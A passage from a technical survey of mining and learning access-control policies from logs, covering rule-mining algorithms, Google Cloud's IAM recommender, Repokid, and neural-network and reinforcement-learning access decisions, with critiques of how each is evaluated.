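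That is reasonable for a computer lab. It's less convincing for a hospital, where some rare requests are emergencies, or for an auditor who needs access once a year. The harm a refusal does depends on what the person needed to do, and counting their requests doesn't measure that.

Bui and colleagues left the Amazon data out of their collection of test policies because the contest data contain eight anonymised attributes for each user and none for the resources, and because in the other Amazon log, some people with identical attributes have different permissions. No rule based on those attributes can reproduce such differences. A manager also can't judge a rule about anonymous codes, however short it is.

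### Grouping similar accesses

*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) starts from groups of accesses instead of single ones. The method first turns numbers into categories, for example times into "working hours" and "non-working hours". It then clusters the log entries with k-modes, an algorithm that groups records that share many values. Each cluster is supposed to correspond to one rule.

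The method finds the rule's conditions by comparing how often a value occurs in the cluster with how often it occurs in the whole log. If nurses account for 98% of a cluster but 30% of the log, and that difference of 68 percentage points exceeds a threshold, "profession = nurse" becomes a condition. If a value is much rarer in the cluster than in the log, the method adds a negative condition, such as "profession is not clerk". It treats relationships such as matching wards the same way.

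This comparison can find a condition only when an attribute value's frequency in a cluster differs from its frequency in the whole log. If the ward log had one cluster for each ward, the method would find the conditions about the ward. But nurses make up 100% of each cluster and 100% of the log, so "nurse" can't become a condition, and the resulting rules would give the clerks access too.

The method then removes one of any two rules that share more than half of their elements, provided this doesn't lower the policy's overall quality. It also extracts patterns from the log entries that the new rules decide wrongly, and uses them to add or remove conditions. This second step wouldn't correct the mistake in the ward example, because the log has no record of a clerk being refused.

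Karimi and colleagues tested a prototype on sample policies. They knew how many rules each policy contained, so they could set the number of clusters to match. They point out that a real organisation can't do this, and suggest trying different numbers and keeping the one that works best on held-out parts of the log. Like the standard tests that Cotrini Jimenez criticises, this check doesn't test how the rules treat people who never requested access.

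Their measure of quality combines brevity with an F1 score, but they calculate precision from rates instead of counts. In the invented table of 1,000 requests near the start, the system granted 80% of rightful requests and 1.1% of wrongful ones, so precision calculated from counts was 0.89. Their formula gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.011), or 0.99, because it doesn't account for wrongful requests outnumbering rightful ones by nine to one. The measure therefore overstates precision wherever most possible requests should be denied.

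Negative conditions make policies shorter, but they are risky when attribute values are missing. Karimi and colleagues replace missing values with "unknown". A file whose label is unknown then satisfies the condition "label is not top-secret", much as the hospital's seal rule failed to block a record without a "sealed" attribute. *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (Bui and Stoller, 2020) avoids this by using a logic with the values true, false and unknown. If the label is unknown, both "label is top-secret" and its negation are unknown. A rule grants access only if its conditions are true. The paper's algorithm builds decision trees with three branches at each test and turns the paths that end in "permit" into rules.

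### Language models as miners and as translators

A general-purpose language model can attempt the whole task from a prompt. More and Sural tested Gemini models and ChatGPT on artificial tables of permissions. They varied the layout of the data and gave the models instructions alone, instructions with a few worked examples, or instructions to reason step by step. The models found compact, valid rules for small systems, but as the numbers of requesters and resources increased, accuracy fell and the policies grew longer than necessary.

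The models in this experiment had an easier task than Rhapsody because their tables were complete, with a definite refusal for every user like Dan or Hana. With a sparse log, even a better model would have had to guess, because the two hospitals would have the same six entries.

In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) give the language model a smaller role. In the first of their LANTERN system's two stages, a user uploads samples of the organisation's log and attribute files, and a language model writes a program that can read them, even if the formats are inconsistent. The prompt includes several hundred lines of source code for a conventional mining algorithm, an improved version of Xu and Stoller's, so that the new program works with it. That algorithm, rather than the language model, then derives the rules, which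 reduces the risk of made-up rules.

In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro translates the rules into a report for managers. Kumar and colleagues prompt it to write as a cybersecurity analyst addressing business leaders, avoid access-control jargon, and connect each kind of access with people's jobs. The report is meant to let managers understand, verify and correct the policy actually in force, which, after years of undocumented changes, may differ a good deal from the one they have in mind. Kumar and colleagues tested the system on synthetic data, including logs in the style of older systems that don't use attributes.

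### Reviewing the result

The main argument for mining rules is that people can review them. A neural network trained on the same log might predict decisions better, but it would give reviewers nothing comparable to read. Bui and Stoller describe the output of policy mining as a draft. If the draft contains the broad rule, the hospital can notice that the rule doesn't mention nurses and correct it before any clerk gains access.

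Mining algorithms can also help reviewers find mistakes in existing permissions. Permissions that people keep after changing jobs usually don't fit any short rule about their current attributes. Xu and Stoller's 2013 algorithm reports such permissions as suspected errors for a person to check. It also reports suspected missing permissions, where a rule would hold almost perfectly if a few more people had access. Xu and Stoller tested this by adding random errors to their sample and synthetic policies, with five excess permissions for each missing one, and measuring the overlap between the reported errors and the real ones (1 means identical, 0 means nothing in common). The overlap was at least 0.94 for excess permissions but fell as low as 0.63 for missing ones. These figures are optimistic because the researchers, to imitate an experienced administrator, chose the settings that gave the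 best match with the errors they had planted.

The main objection to mining is that logs include things people should not have done, and this misuse often follows a pattern, which makes it harder to handle than random errors. Suppose the clerks aren't allowed to read the handover files, but the old system never stopped them and both look every month out of curiosity. The log now has eight entries. The broad rule reproduces all of them and grants nothing extra, so its reliability is 1. The narrow rule is longer and would refuse a quarter of the entries. The broad rule therefore gets the better score under Xu and Stoller's measure, whatever the weights, even though it permits the misuse.

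Frequency of use doesn't reliably separate proper access from improper access either. Xu and Stoller's version for logs treats rarely used permissions as more suspect. This can catch someone who opened a file once by mistake, but it also flags an auditor who needs access once a year and treats a clerk's daily snooping as normal work.

So the reviewer has to know what each job requires, which the log doesn't show and managers often don't know. A language model told to explain the business logic of every rule could make the review harder by inventing a plausible reason. It might write that ward staff share handover information to ensure continuity of care, even though nobody at the hospital ever had that reason for giving the clerks access.

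Reviewers would probably do better with a list of the people affected. Bui and colleagues' tool can show every permission that each rule grants, and Cedar's analysis can find requests that one set of rules allows and another denies. For the original six accesses, the narrow and broad rules differ only on Dan and Hana, and the ward manager can answer a question about two clerks without knowing anything about access control. Nothing in the eight-entry log would lead a miner to propose the narrow rule, so there would be no difference to show her. She would have to read a list of eight people who all use the file regularly and ask why two of them are clerks.

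## Google Cloud's recommendations to remove unused permissions

An organisation that already has permissions in place can use its logs to find the ones nobody uses, which is a smaller job than writing new rules. Google Cloud, which rents computing and storage to other organisations, has offered a tool for this since 2019, called the identity and access management (IAM) recommender. It runs on the accounts of live customers. Yadav and Zhang (2020), in *Under the hood*, report that the tool generates and rechecks hundreds of millions of recommendations a day.

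*Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* (Wang and Yadav, 2019) gives the example of a user called Anita. When her project started, an administrator named Elisa didn't understand what Anita needed, so she gave her the Project Editor role, which has more than two thousand permissions. Anita works with virtual machines every day and occasionally uses stored files. The recommender suggests replacing Editor with two narrower roles, Compute Engine Admin and Storage Object Viewer, and Elisa decides whether to accept.

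### From 90 days of use to a smaller role

The recommender first compares the permissions in a requester's role with those the requester used in the last 90 days, or since the role was granted if that was more recent. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* defines "used" broadly. Someone who edits a virtual machine in the web console also uses the permission to view its settings, because the page displays them. A program that only checks with Google whether it has certain permissions also counts as using all of them.

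Next, a learned model predicts which unused permissions the requester will still need. Wang and Yadav write that 90 days of use can be an incomplete record because people go on holiday and some scheduled jobs rarely run.

The recommender then looks for a role, or a combination of roles, that covers both the used and the predicted permissions. In one of Google's examples, a program's account has the Editor role, with 5,069 permissions. In 90 days it used four of them, to create, delete, read and list stored files. The model predicts the account will also need a fifth, to look up information about the project. The recommender suggests replacing Editor with Storage Object Admin, which includes all five.

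Finding the best combination of roles is a version of the set cover problem. Suppose an account needs permissions A, B and C. One role contains A, B and ten permissions the account doesn't need, a second contains C and five others, and a third contains all three and 200 others. The first two together grant 15 excess permissions, compared with 200 for the third. Comparing combinations is easy with three roles, but Google has hundreds, and each additional role doubles the number of possible combinations. Yadav and Zhang write that the recommender uses a cost function to find roles that cover the needed permissions, then picks the least risky option. That option may include more permissions than another, since 200 permissions to view things may be safer than ten that include changing other people's access.

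If no existing role fits well, the recommender may suggest a custom role with only the used and predicted permissions. The customer then has to maintain that role. Google maintains the predefined roles and regularly adds or removes permissions, so an account with a predefined role can gain access after a cleanup without the customer granting it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how AWS accidentally expanded access in this way in December 2021, when it added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service, which was supposed to see only metadata.

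### How the model predicts future needs

The model predicts, from the permissions someone has used, which others they need to do their job. One signal is which permissions people use together. Suppose 1,000 accounts used permissions A and B, and 900 of them also used C. If another account has used A and B but not C, that is good evidence that it will need C. It would be little evidence if only 20 of the 1,000 had used C.

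The predefined roles provide a second signal, because Google's staff grouped permissions that they thought people would need together. This signal can help even when few people have used a service yet.

The model also uses word embeddings, which turn each permission's name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings are close together. For example, `bigquery.datasets.get` and `bigquery.tables.list`, two permissions for Google's data analysis service, are very close. The model can therefore treat them as related even if few accounts in its training data used both. However, permissions with similar names can carry different risks, such as the permissions to view a table and to delete it.

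Google trains a shared model on the behaviour of many customers. To protect their privacy, it removes user IDs and discards any pattern of use that isn't common enough across Google Cloud. It aims for k-anonymity, meaning each remaining record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Google can then adapt the shared model to one organisation through federated learning, a way of training a model without exporting the organisation's data.

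Discarding rare patterns protects privacy, but it probably makes the shared model worse at filling the gaps it is meant to cover. If only one company performs a certain yearly task, that pattern of use is probably too rare to keep, and only the version of the model adapted to that company could learn it from use.

Without the model, the recommender would treat every permission unused for 90 days as excess. The model can only add some of them back, so it makes the recommendations more lenient. If it wrongly predicts a need, the requester keeps an unnecessary permission they already had, but if it fails to predict a need, they may lose access they will need later.

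### Changes that can only narrow access

According to Google Cloud, accepting a recommendation never increases a requester's access, with one exception. Some service agents, which are accounts that Google's services use to act on a customer's behalf, automatically receive a special role when they are created. If an administrator has replaced that role with Owner, Editor or Viewer, the recommender may suggest restoring the original role to keep Google's services working, even if it contains permissions that the replacement lacks.

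A different way to guarantee narrowing is to leave the old rules alone and add a second test. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (2022) describes a system that generates new policies and joins them to the existing ones with a logical AND:

```
allowed after the change = allowed by old rules and allowed by new rules
```

However bad the new rules are, they can't allow a request that the old rules refused.

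There is a strong argument for letting learned models remove permissions before letting them grant any. A program can check that the model gives no one new access by comparing the permissions before and after, so administrators don't have to trust the model on this. Someone who manipulates the model's training data may be able to keep excess access but can't gain more. Any new mistakes the model makes deny people access they should have, and administrators can usually reverse them.

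The guarantee is less reassuring when refusing access is dangerous. A company is less secure if an engineer can't shut down a hijacked server because the recommender removed that permission. Removing permissions also can't help people who have too little access. They need a tool that suggests new grants, which the guarantee can't cover. In September 2026 Google released a preview of Policy Assist, which uses AI to help suggest roles for individual requesters, according to Google Cloud's *Policy Intelligence release notes*.

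The recommender also doesn't cover conditional role grants, the part of Google Cloud that most resembles ABAC. An administrator can attach a condition to a role grant, for example that it applies only during office hours. If the contractor on the Harbour project had such a grant, the recommender would produce no findings for it, even if most of its permissions were unused. It also can't suggest limiting an existing grant to office hours, because its recommendations remove or replace roles.

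Logs can be used to narrow such conditions, as D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, show for Amazon's cloud. Their tool has no learned prediction model. It keeps the structure of the existing policy and finds the tightest values that still allow every request in the log. In their example, teaching assistants may upload files anywhere in a course's storage. The log has two uploads:

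```
plclass/fall/grade/h1/luke.doc
plclass/fall/grade/t1/jane.doc
```

Both paths begin with `plclass/fall/grade/`, so the tool limits uploads to that folder. This still lets assistants upload graded work for other students. The tool narrows the range of allowed network addresses in the same way. The original policy allowed encryption requests from any address, but all the requests in the log came from addresses beginning with 10.226, so the new policy allows requests only from those addresses.

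### Yearly tasks, emergencies and intruders

The recommender uses only about the last 90 days of usage data, so if an auditor needs a permission on one day a year, the data omits that use for about 275 days. During that time, whether the auditor keeps the permission depends on the model's prediction or on an administrator who knows about the audit. Customers can get recommendations after only 30 or 60 days of data, though the recommendations may be less accurate, but they can't extend the window beyond 90 days.

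A program's source code can show which permissions it needs but hasn't used yet. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted excess permissions by looking for calls in the code, so their method can find a yearly job that hasn't run yet. No equivalent source shows which permissions the auditor will need.

Emergency permissions are harder still, because if all goes well nobody uses them for years. Since May 2026, Google has offered a preview feature that lets an administrator replace a group's permanent role with temporary access on request, instead of removing the permissions outright. Google Cloud recommends this for "infrequent but critical tasks". The access lasts eight hours by default. If someone has to approve each request, the company needs an approver available at any hour.

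fwd:cloudsec's *Least Privilege is a Conversation* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes the difficulty of generating policies from real usage, which it calls "a cave entrance littered with bones". It also raises the problem of a restricted role refusing access during an incident. The speaker addresses this with a set of AI agents, one of which detects refusals, contacts the person affected and drafts a change to restore access for the security team to review.

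An intruder creates the opposite problem. Suppose someone steals Anita's password before Elisa has replaced the Editor role. The recommender never suggests removing a permission that an account used in the last 90 days, so every permission the intruder uses now looks like one that Anita needs. The intruder may not even have to read or change anything, because an obvious first step is to check which permissions the stolen account holds, and Google counts this as using all the permissions checked. This follows from Google's published rules and isn't a reported attack. Still, administrators shouldn't use the recommender to clean up an account after a break-in without first separating the intruder's activity from the owner's.

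D'Antoni and colleagues explicitly assume that the logs contain no malicious requests. They consider this reasonable because companies often run applications in a trial mode before opening them to users. The assumption is much harder to justify for the recommender, which uses logs from accounts in daily use.

### Applying recommendations automatically

The recommender doesn't apply its own recommendations. A customer can write a program to apply them, but Google Cloud warns that it "cannot guarantee" that no recommendation will ever block access someone needs. The company suggests that customers might automate most changes but review those that affect many permissions or certain roles. As a fixed safeguard against one kind of lockout, the recommender won't suggest removing or replacing the Owner role on a project if only one requester holds it.

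Google also sells an add-on that applies the recommendations to accounts used by programs. Google Cloud's *Mengotomatiskan rekomendasi IAM menggunakan playbook*, a setup guide, explains that the add-on is off by default and, once on, waits for approval before each change. Customers can set it to remove permissions automatically. The add-on needs an account that can change the permissions of any user in the organisation. An intruder who took over that account could grant themselves any permission, so customers who install the add-on have to protect the account.

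The recommendations can also be wrong because of a fault at Google. On 13 October 2025, Google announced an ongoing issue that might make them inaccurate and out of date, warned that removing permissions could break existing processes, and told customers to check usage before making changes. It announced a fix on 22 October. Yadav and Zhang wrote in 2020 that automated checks halt the system when its results deviate from a baseline, but customers evidently couldn't rely on those checks alone.

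Netflix built a tool called Repokid that automatically removes unused permissions from its applications, based on use alone. In *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), McPeak, one of Repokid's developers, says this approach fails for applications that need a permission only infrequently. Netflix excludes these applications, which he says are relatively few, and reviews them by hand. If Repokid breaks an application, the team can restore its earlier permissions with the push of a button. A quick conversation is enough for developers to get a permission back, because Repokid will remove it again if they don't use it.

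McPeak says this eventually produces "perfect least-privilege policies", because each application keeps only the permissions it has used. But Repokid would also keep any permission that an intruder had used.

### Measured results

Google has published a few customer results. Yadav and Zhang (2020), in *Achieve least privilege with less effort using IAM Recommender*, report that Veolia, a French resource management company, removed 1.2 million permissions from over 1,000 accounts in one cleanup. Uber removed Editor roles daily, using a separate risk engine to decide which removals needed a human check. Sytsma and Mishra (2021), in *Enforcing least privilege by bulk-applying IAM recommendations*, say Veolia's cleanup had "no adverse effects", but don't explain how anyone checked for them.

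The number of permissions removed is a poor measure of safety. Replacing about 600 roles as broad as Anita's would be enough to remove all 1.2 million. In one of Google's examples, a recommendation removes 2,998 permissions but gives the account a role that lets it act as other programs' accounts. That ability may be more dangerous than most of the permissions removed. There are no public figures on how often following the recommender's advice removed access that people later needed, or how often people used the permissions its model predicted they would need.

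D'Antoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested a comparable tool on 11 real roles volunteered by coworkers, using three months of logs from 2023. It removed 76% of the allowed actions on average and cut one role from 726 actions to 20. To test for false refusals, they built policies from the first part of each log and applied them to the whole log. Policies based on the first half allowed every request. With only the first 10%, the policy for one role allowed 62% of requests, because programs often create files or other resources early on and delete or move them later. These are good results for routine work, but three months of logs can't show whether a policy would block a yearly task.

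In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) studied people, whose behaviour is less regular than that of programs, using 4.7 million log events from 38 users of Amazon's cloud at one software company. Active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the full 16 months. Some of that difference probably comes from people changing jobs, but a short window still misses a lot of what they do. Sanders and Yue left out programs' accounts because these behaved so consistently that simple methods already worked well. This supports Google's advice to start a cleanup with such accounts, many of which receive the Editor role by default.

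They compared two methods by building policies from one period and testing them on the next. The first granted each user whatever they had done in the last 3 to 120 days. The second mined attribute rules from 30 days of logs. Depending on how they weighted refused requests against unused access, the attribute rules could allow more of the later requests than the 120-day version of the first method, or grant less unused access than the 3-day version. But like Cotrini Jimenez's test, this one favours policies that refuse more, because it penalises a policy for keeping an emergency permission that nobody needed during the test period.

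It is less clear how much a learned model adds to a simple list of used permissions. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, compared such a list with two learning methods on 5.2 million log entries. The list did quite well when granting an unneeded permission and withholding a needed one counted as equally serious errors. Google could run a similar test by comparing its recommendations with and without the predicted permissions, and counting how many of the predicted permissions people later used.

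## Replacing the rules with a neural network

An administrator can read mined rules and role recommendations before they take effect. In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a system without that step. A neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, decides each request directly from the recorded facts about the requester and the resource. Other researchers had already let simpler learned models decide requests, but this paper began a line of work on deep networks, which have many layers of weights.

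Nobi and colleagues argue that rules require two kinds of skilled work. An administrator has to turn raw records into useful attributes, for example by combining a customer's joining date, spending and credit history into status = platinum, and then write rules about those attributes. The network uses the raw records directly. The paper calls these records metadata, and they exist as soon as an organisation's other software is running. Nobi and colleagues also expect a network to handle people and files that were not in the training data better than mined rules do.

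### How the network decides

The network takes numbers as input, but most of the records are categories. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. If a hospital has four professions, a nurse becomes 1000 and a clerk 0100. Each fact fills one row, and the rows form a grid of zeros and ones, like a small black-and-white image. Nobi and colleagues fed these grids to three types of network that other researchers had designed to recognise images.

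The grid becomes very wide when a fact has thousands of possible values. For Amazon's data, the values were therefore numbered and each number was written in binary, so 7,000 values need 13 columns instead of 7,000. This saves memory, but two unrelated values may share most of their digits.

For each operation, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the requester should have that permission. Training adjusts the weights to bring these numbers closer to the existing permissions, with 1 for granted and 0 for refused. A component called the decision engine looks up the facts, runs the network and grants the requested operation if its number is above 0.5. With invented outputs, the result might look like this:

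| Operation | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| read | 0.97 | grant |
| edit | 0.52 | grant |
| delete | 0.08 | refuse |
| share | 0.49 | refuse |

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both errors are equally harmful. Suppose the output *p* really is the probability that a request is rightful, and a false grant does *k* times as much harm as a false refusal. Granting then has an expected harm of *k* × (1 − *p*), and refusing has an expected harm of *p*. Granting is the better choice only if

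```
p > k / (k + 1)
```

If a false grant and a false denial are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false grant is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and the hospital should refuse the edit in the table. Nobi and colleagues used 0.5 in every experiment. They say an organisation could change the threshold, but warn that improving one error rate will probably make another worse.

### Two Amazon datasets and eight synthetic ones

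Researchers rely heavily on two access datasets that Amazon published, because few other real ones are public. The contest dataset contains 32,769 past decisions about employees' requests, each with eight facts about the employee, a number identifying the resource, and the outcome. The access-samples dataset covers more than 36,000 users and 27,000 permissions. Nobi and colleagues used only its seven most requested permissions, which left 4,224 users.

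The researchers produced the other eight datasets with a method from Xu and Stoller, in which a program generates rules, creates users and resources that fit them, and works out the resulting permissions. Each dataset has 4,500 to 6,000 users, 4,500 to 7,194 resources and four operations. In the six datasets with more than eight facts about each user and resource, the researchers hid all but the first eight from the learning methods. This imitates an organisation whose reasons for granting access are only partly recorded.

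They trained each method on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. On the synthetic sets with the most entries, the networks' F1 scores were 0.03 to 0.09 higher than those of a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The comparison with two mining algorithms and an existing decision engine that uses a random forest came out as follows:

| Method | Wrongful requests granted | Rightful requests granted |
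|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | below 5% on most balanced sets | above 95% on most balanced sets |
| Random-forest decision engine | 6% to 23% on synthetic sets | below 90% on average |
| Rhapsody | among the lowest | 20% to 85% |
| Xu and Stoller's algorithm | among the lowest | 0% to 25% |

The mined rules' low rates of correct grants partly reflect the algorithms' purpose. Xu and Stoller's 2013 algorithm is designed to reproduce a complete list of permissions and treats anything missing from the list as forbidden. If the experimenter sets aside a fifth of the permissions for testing, the algorithm will tend to produce rules that exclude them. This is a weakness in an organisation with incomplete records, but the test provides little evidence of how well the algorithm works with a complete list.

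The synthetic test was also easier than real access control in one respect. The smallest dataset has 4,500 users and 4,500 resources, but it includes only 10,964 of the 20.25 million possible pairs. For one operation, 4,581 of the included pairs, or about 42%, were refusals. In most organisations, nearly all possible pairs of a person and a file should be refusals, and the experiment doesn't show what the network would do with the other 20 million pairs.

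On Amazon's data, the networks had no clear advantage over the other learning methods. About 93% of the contest dataset consists of grants, so a system that granted every request would have a precision of 0.93, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.96, despite granting all the wrongful ones. The networks did well on F1 here, but their false grant rate was high.

The access-samples dataset has the opposite imbalance, with about 75% refusals, and the networks granted relatively few of the requests that should have been granted. In this Amazon log, some people with identical attributes also have different permissions, so neither a network nor a mined rule can get all of them right. Newer, more capable models would have the same problem, because the data doesn't include what distinguishes these people. Nobi and colleagues say the Amazon datasets cover only a small part of the company and don't show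 the complexity of its access control as a whole. They may be right, but then the evidence in favor of the networks comes from data generated by a program.

### A 5% false grant rate

A system with a false grant rate of 5% grants 50,000 out of a million requests that it should refuse. The number would be smaller in ordinary use, because employees mostly request access they are allowed to have. If 95% of a million requests are rightful, the system should refuse only 50,000, and it wrongly grants 2,500 of those. With a correct grant rate of 95%, it also refuses 47,500 rightful requests, so staff would mostly notice the wrongful refusals.

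An intruder with a stolen account requests access differently from employees, and may try every file. If the account has no right to any of 4,500 files and the network's errors are spread evenly, trying them all would open about 225. A trained network also returns the same decision for the same facts, so a request that works once will keep working until the weights or the facts change.

The best argument for accepting such errors is that the permissions people manage by hand are also wrong. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's applications held hundreds of permissions for every one or two they needed. But a network that learns from existing permissions is trained to treat the excess ones as correct, so a fair comparison would need an independent record of who ought to have access. In the 2022 experiments, only the synthetic data had such a record.

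Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured the effect of incorrect access decisions in the training data, using a model made of decision trees instead of a neural network. On their document-management policy, the model granted about 11% of the requests it should have denied when all the training decisions were correct. This rose to about 30% when they flipped 15% of the training decisions at random. They had given the rare grants extra weight in training. Without that weighting, the model trained on the flipped data denied most of the requests it should have granted.

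Raising the threshold for granting access until only 1% of wrongful requests were granted made the model refuse 70% of rightful requests under the document-management policy and 22% under a workforce policy. An organisation can therefore choose a low false grant rate, but with a model like this one it may have to refuse most rightful requests.

### Explaining a decision

When a rule engine refuses a request, an administrator can find the rule responsible. A neural network has weights instead of rules, so Nobi and colleagues tried two ways of interpreting its decisions.

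Integrated gradients gives each fact a score for its contribution to one decision. The method starts from a neutral input, for example all zeros, and moves in small steps to the real one. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each fact:

```
score of a fact = (real value − neutral value)
                  × average response of the output along the way
```

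The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the neutral input. In one example, a user called Dave received access to a project, and the two facts with the highest scores were one about him and one about the project.

The scores don't show how the facts work together, as Nobi and colleagues acknowledge. Let *x* be 1 if the requester is a nurse and *y* be 1 if the requester works on the right ward. Two very different policies give a nurse on the right ward the same scores:

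```
both required:   output = x × y            scores 0.5 and 0.5
either enough:   output = x + y − x × y    scores 0.5 and 0.5
```

*x* and *y* both rise from 0 to 1 along the path from the neutral input. The response to *x* rises from 0 to 1 under the first policy and falls from 1 to 0 under the second. The average response is therefore 0.5 in both cases, even though the second policy would let in every nurse in the hospital.

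Nobi and colleagues tested the scores by changing facts about users. The network refused another user, Carol, but granted her request after they replaced two facts about her with Dave's. They then took all 4,581 refusals for one operation and replaced facts in order of their influence on grants in general. Changing the most influential fact turned about 5% of the refusals into grants, and changing two turned about a third. The share rose above half as they changed more facts, but fell below 40% when they changed a sixth. The ranking therefore roughly indicates which facts matter, but does not reliably predict the network's decisions. An attacker could use the same information to decide which facts to falsify.

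The other method, which Nobi and colleagues call knowledge transferring, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree learns from the network's probabilities instead of the original permissions, and each path through it can be read as a rule. They limited the tree to eight successive tests. Part of its explanation for Dave's access was that one of the facts about him had a value between 31 and 63. In their data, these numbers are arbitrary codes for categories, so the explanation is like saying that Dave got access because his department is in the middle of a list.

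The tree only approximates the network, so where the two disagree, the tree explains a decision that the network didn't make. If they agreed on every request, the organisation could replace the network with the tree and use analysis tools like Cedar's. Cedar's solver can prove that the system never allows a certain kind of request, but neither of the two methods for explaining networks can, because they describe only particular decisions or general tendencies.

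*LLMAC* (2026) describes a language model that returns a decision with a written rationale. The model was trained on generated examples of requests and correct decisions. An employee would find the rationale easier to understand than a list of scores. But the rationale is also an output of the model, and it can sound sensible without describing what led to the decision.

### Changing one permission

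Suppose the hospital decides that Dan, the clerk in cardiology, may now edit the handover file. In a rule engine, an administrator adds a rule. A neural network doesn't store Dan's permission in a separate place, so someone has to change the weights by training it further.

A much simplified network might have one weight for each profession and one for each ward. It adds the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability, which is above 0.5 when the total is above 0. To get Dan above the threshold, training raises the weight for clerks from −1.0 to −0.7 and the weight for cardiology from 0.6 to 0.9. The weight for technicians stays at −0.8.

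| Requester in cardiology | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dan, a clerk | −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4, probability 0.40, refuse | −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, probability 0.55, grant |
| Theo, a technician | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, probability 0.45, refuse | −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, probability 0.52, grant |

Theo can now edit the file, although nobody decided that he should. Any other clerk in cardiology has gained access too, because the network's only inputs are the recorded facts, and its output is the same for two people whose facts are the same. An ABAC rule about cardiology clerks would also give all of them access, but an administrator could write a rule that names Dan.

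Nobi and colleagues think retraining the whole network for each change takes too much computation. They suggest fine-tuning, which continues the training with new examples, but warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses things it learned earlier. They leave this problem to future research.

An organisation could at least look for side effects by running the old and new networks on every possible request. In *Environment Aware Deep Learning Based Access Control Model* (2024), Chhetri, Bhatt and colleagues ran a later version of the network on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer. The network took an average of 1.82 milliseconds to decide all four operations for one requester and one resource. At that speed, the 20.25 million requester-resource pairs in the smallest dataset would take about ten hours, and a normal server would be much faster. Finding the changed decisions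 is therefore practical for an organisation of this size. Someone would still have to judge each change, and if one decision in a thousand changed, there would be 81,000 of them.

Taking permissions away is also difficult. *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning* (Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2023) proposes administering such systems through machine unlearning, a group of techniques that remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. But removing the examples in which a clerk had access doesn't train the network to deny him. If it was also trained on several similar clerks who still have access, it may grant his request because he resembles them.

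### Learning from owners' feedback

Another approach is to let the system keep learning while it is in use. In the design by Karimi, Abdelhakim and Joshi (2021), in *Adaptive ABAC Policy Learning*, the system decides a request, the owners of the resource say whether they agree, and the system adjusts. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards and penalties. Their main example is a home with connected devices, whose owners are unlikely to write good access rules. The reward for one decision adds up the owners' views:

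```
for each owner:
    + a   if the system and the owner both permit
    + b   if both refuse
    − c   if the system permits and the owner would refuse
    − d   if the system refuses and the owner would permit
```

If a system lets a neighbour unlock the front door and only one of the two owners agrees, the reward is *a* − *c*. With all four weights at 1, as in the experiments, the reward is 0 and the system learns nothing from the disagreement. If *c* is raised to 5, the reward is −4 and the system becomes less likely to allow this next time.

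Karimi and colleagues count an owner's silence as agreement because, they say, owners usually respond only when they disagree. This is risky because an owner who is on holiday or never looks at the log appears to approve every false grant. People complain about refusals but rarely about excess access, so the system may drift towards granting too much. The experiments couldn't show this because the feedback came from recorded or generated decisions rather than from people.

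Explicit approvals aren't always a good guide either. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) collected 14,682 decisions people made about apps' requests for access. Participants refused 55% of the requests in the sensitive category, fewer than the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that people trusted the reputable apps in the study even when a request had nothing to do with the task. A system trained on these decisions would learn to approve such requests too. Past approvals can also contain bias against particular groups.

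The system also has to try out different answers to learn. One method Karimi and colleagues tested answers a small share of requests at random, 1% in the setting that worked best on Amazon's contest data. Half of those random answers are grants, so out of a million requests that should be refused, the system would grant about 5,000 by chance, however well it had learned the policy.

On the contest data, the best methods made the wrong decision 5.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a model that learned from the correct answers directly. About 93% of those requests were granted, so a system that granted everything would have been wrong only about 7% of the time, but Karimi and colleagues call the methods' results very impressive. On their generated datasets, the best of the four basic methods had error rates between 3% and 11%.

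The approach should be most useful when the policy changes, since nobody has to retrain the system. Karimi and colleagues tested this by switching to a different set of rules after 5,600 requests, and reported a slight rise in the error rate before the system adapted. But their error rate is an average over all requests since the start, which hides sudden failures. If a system had been wrong on 11% of the first 5,600 requests and then got the next 100 all wrong, the average would rise only to 12.6%.

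The researchers accept that wrong decisions are inevitable while the system learns. During that time, an organisation can keep its old access control in force and use the old system's decisions as feedback, or deny access to sensitive resources by default. Even so, the researchers recommend the method only for settings that are not highly sensitive.

### Emergencies, AI agents and a place behind the rules

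The original network had no information about the circumstances of a request. Chhetri and colleagues added this information, using an oil factory as their example. If sensors detect a fire or a storm warning raises the threat level, the system should stop most workers from operating the pumps and open the exit doors for everyone. On synthetic data, their network made the right decision 95.9% of the time and granted 94% of the requests it should have granted. Together with its precision of 97.1%, these figures imply that it also granted about 2.4% of the requests it should have denied.

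However, the researchers produced the training data by writing rules about the threat level and applying them to existing datasets. The factory would have to do something similar unless it had records of many past emergencies. It would then have a correct rule and a network that imitates it with some errors. If the 6% of legitimate requests that the network refuses included requests to open an exit door, people could be trapped in a fire. Hand-written rules are better for rare events that people can foresee and describe.

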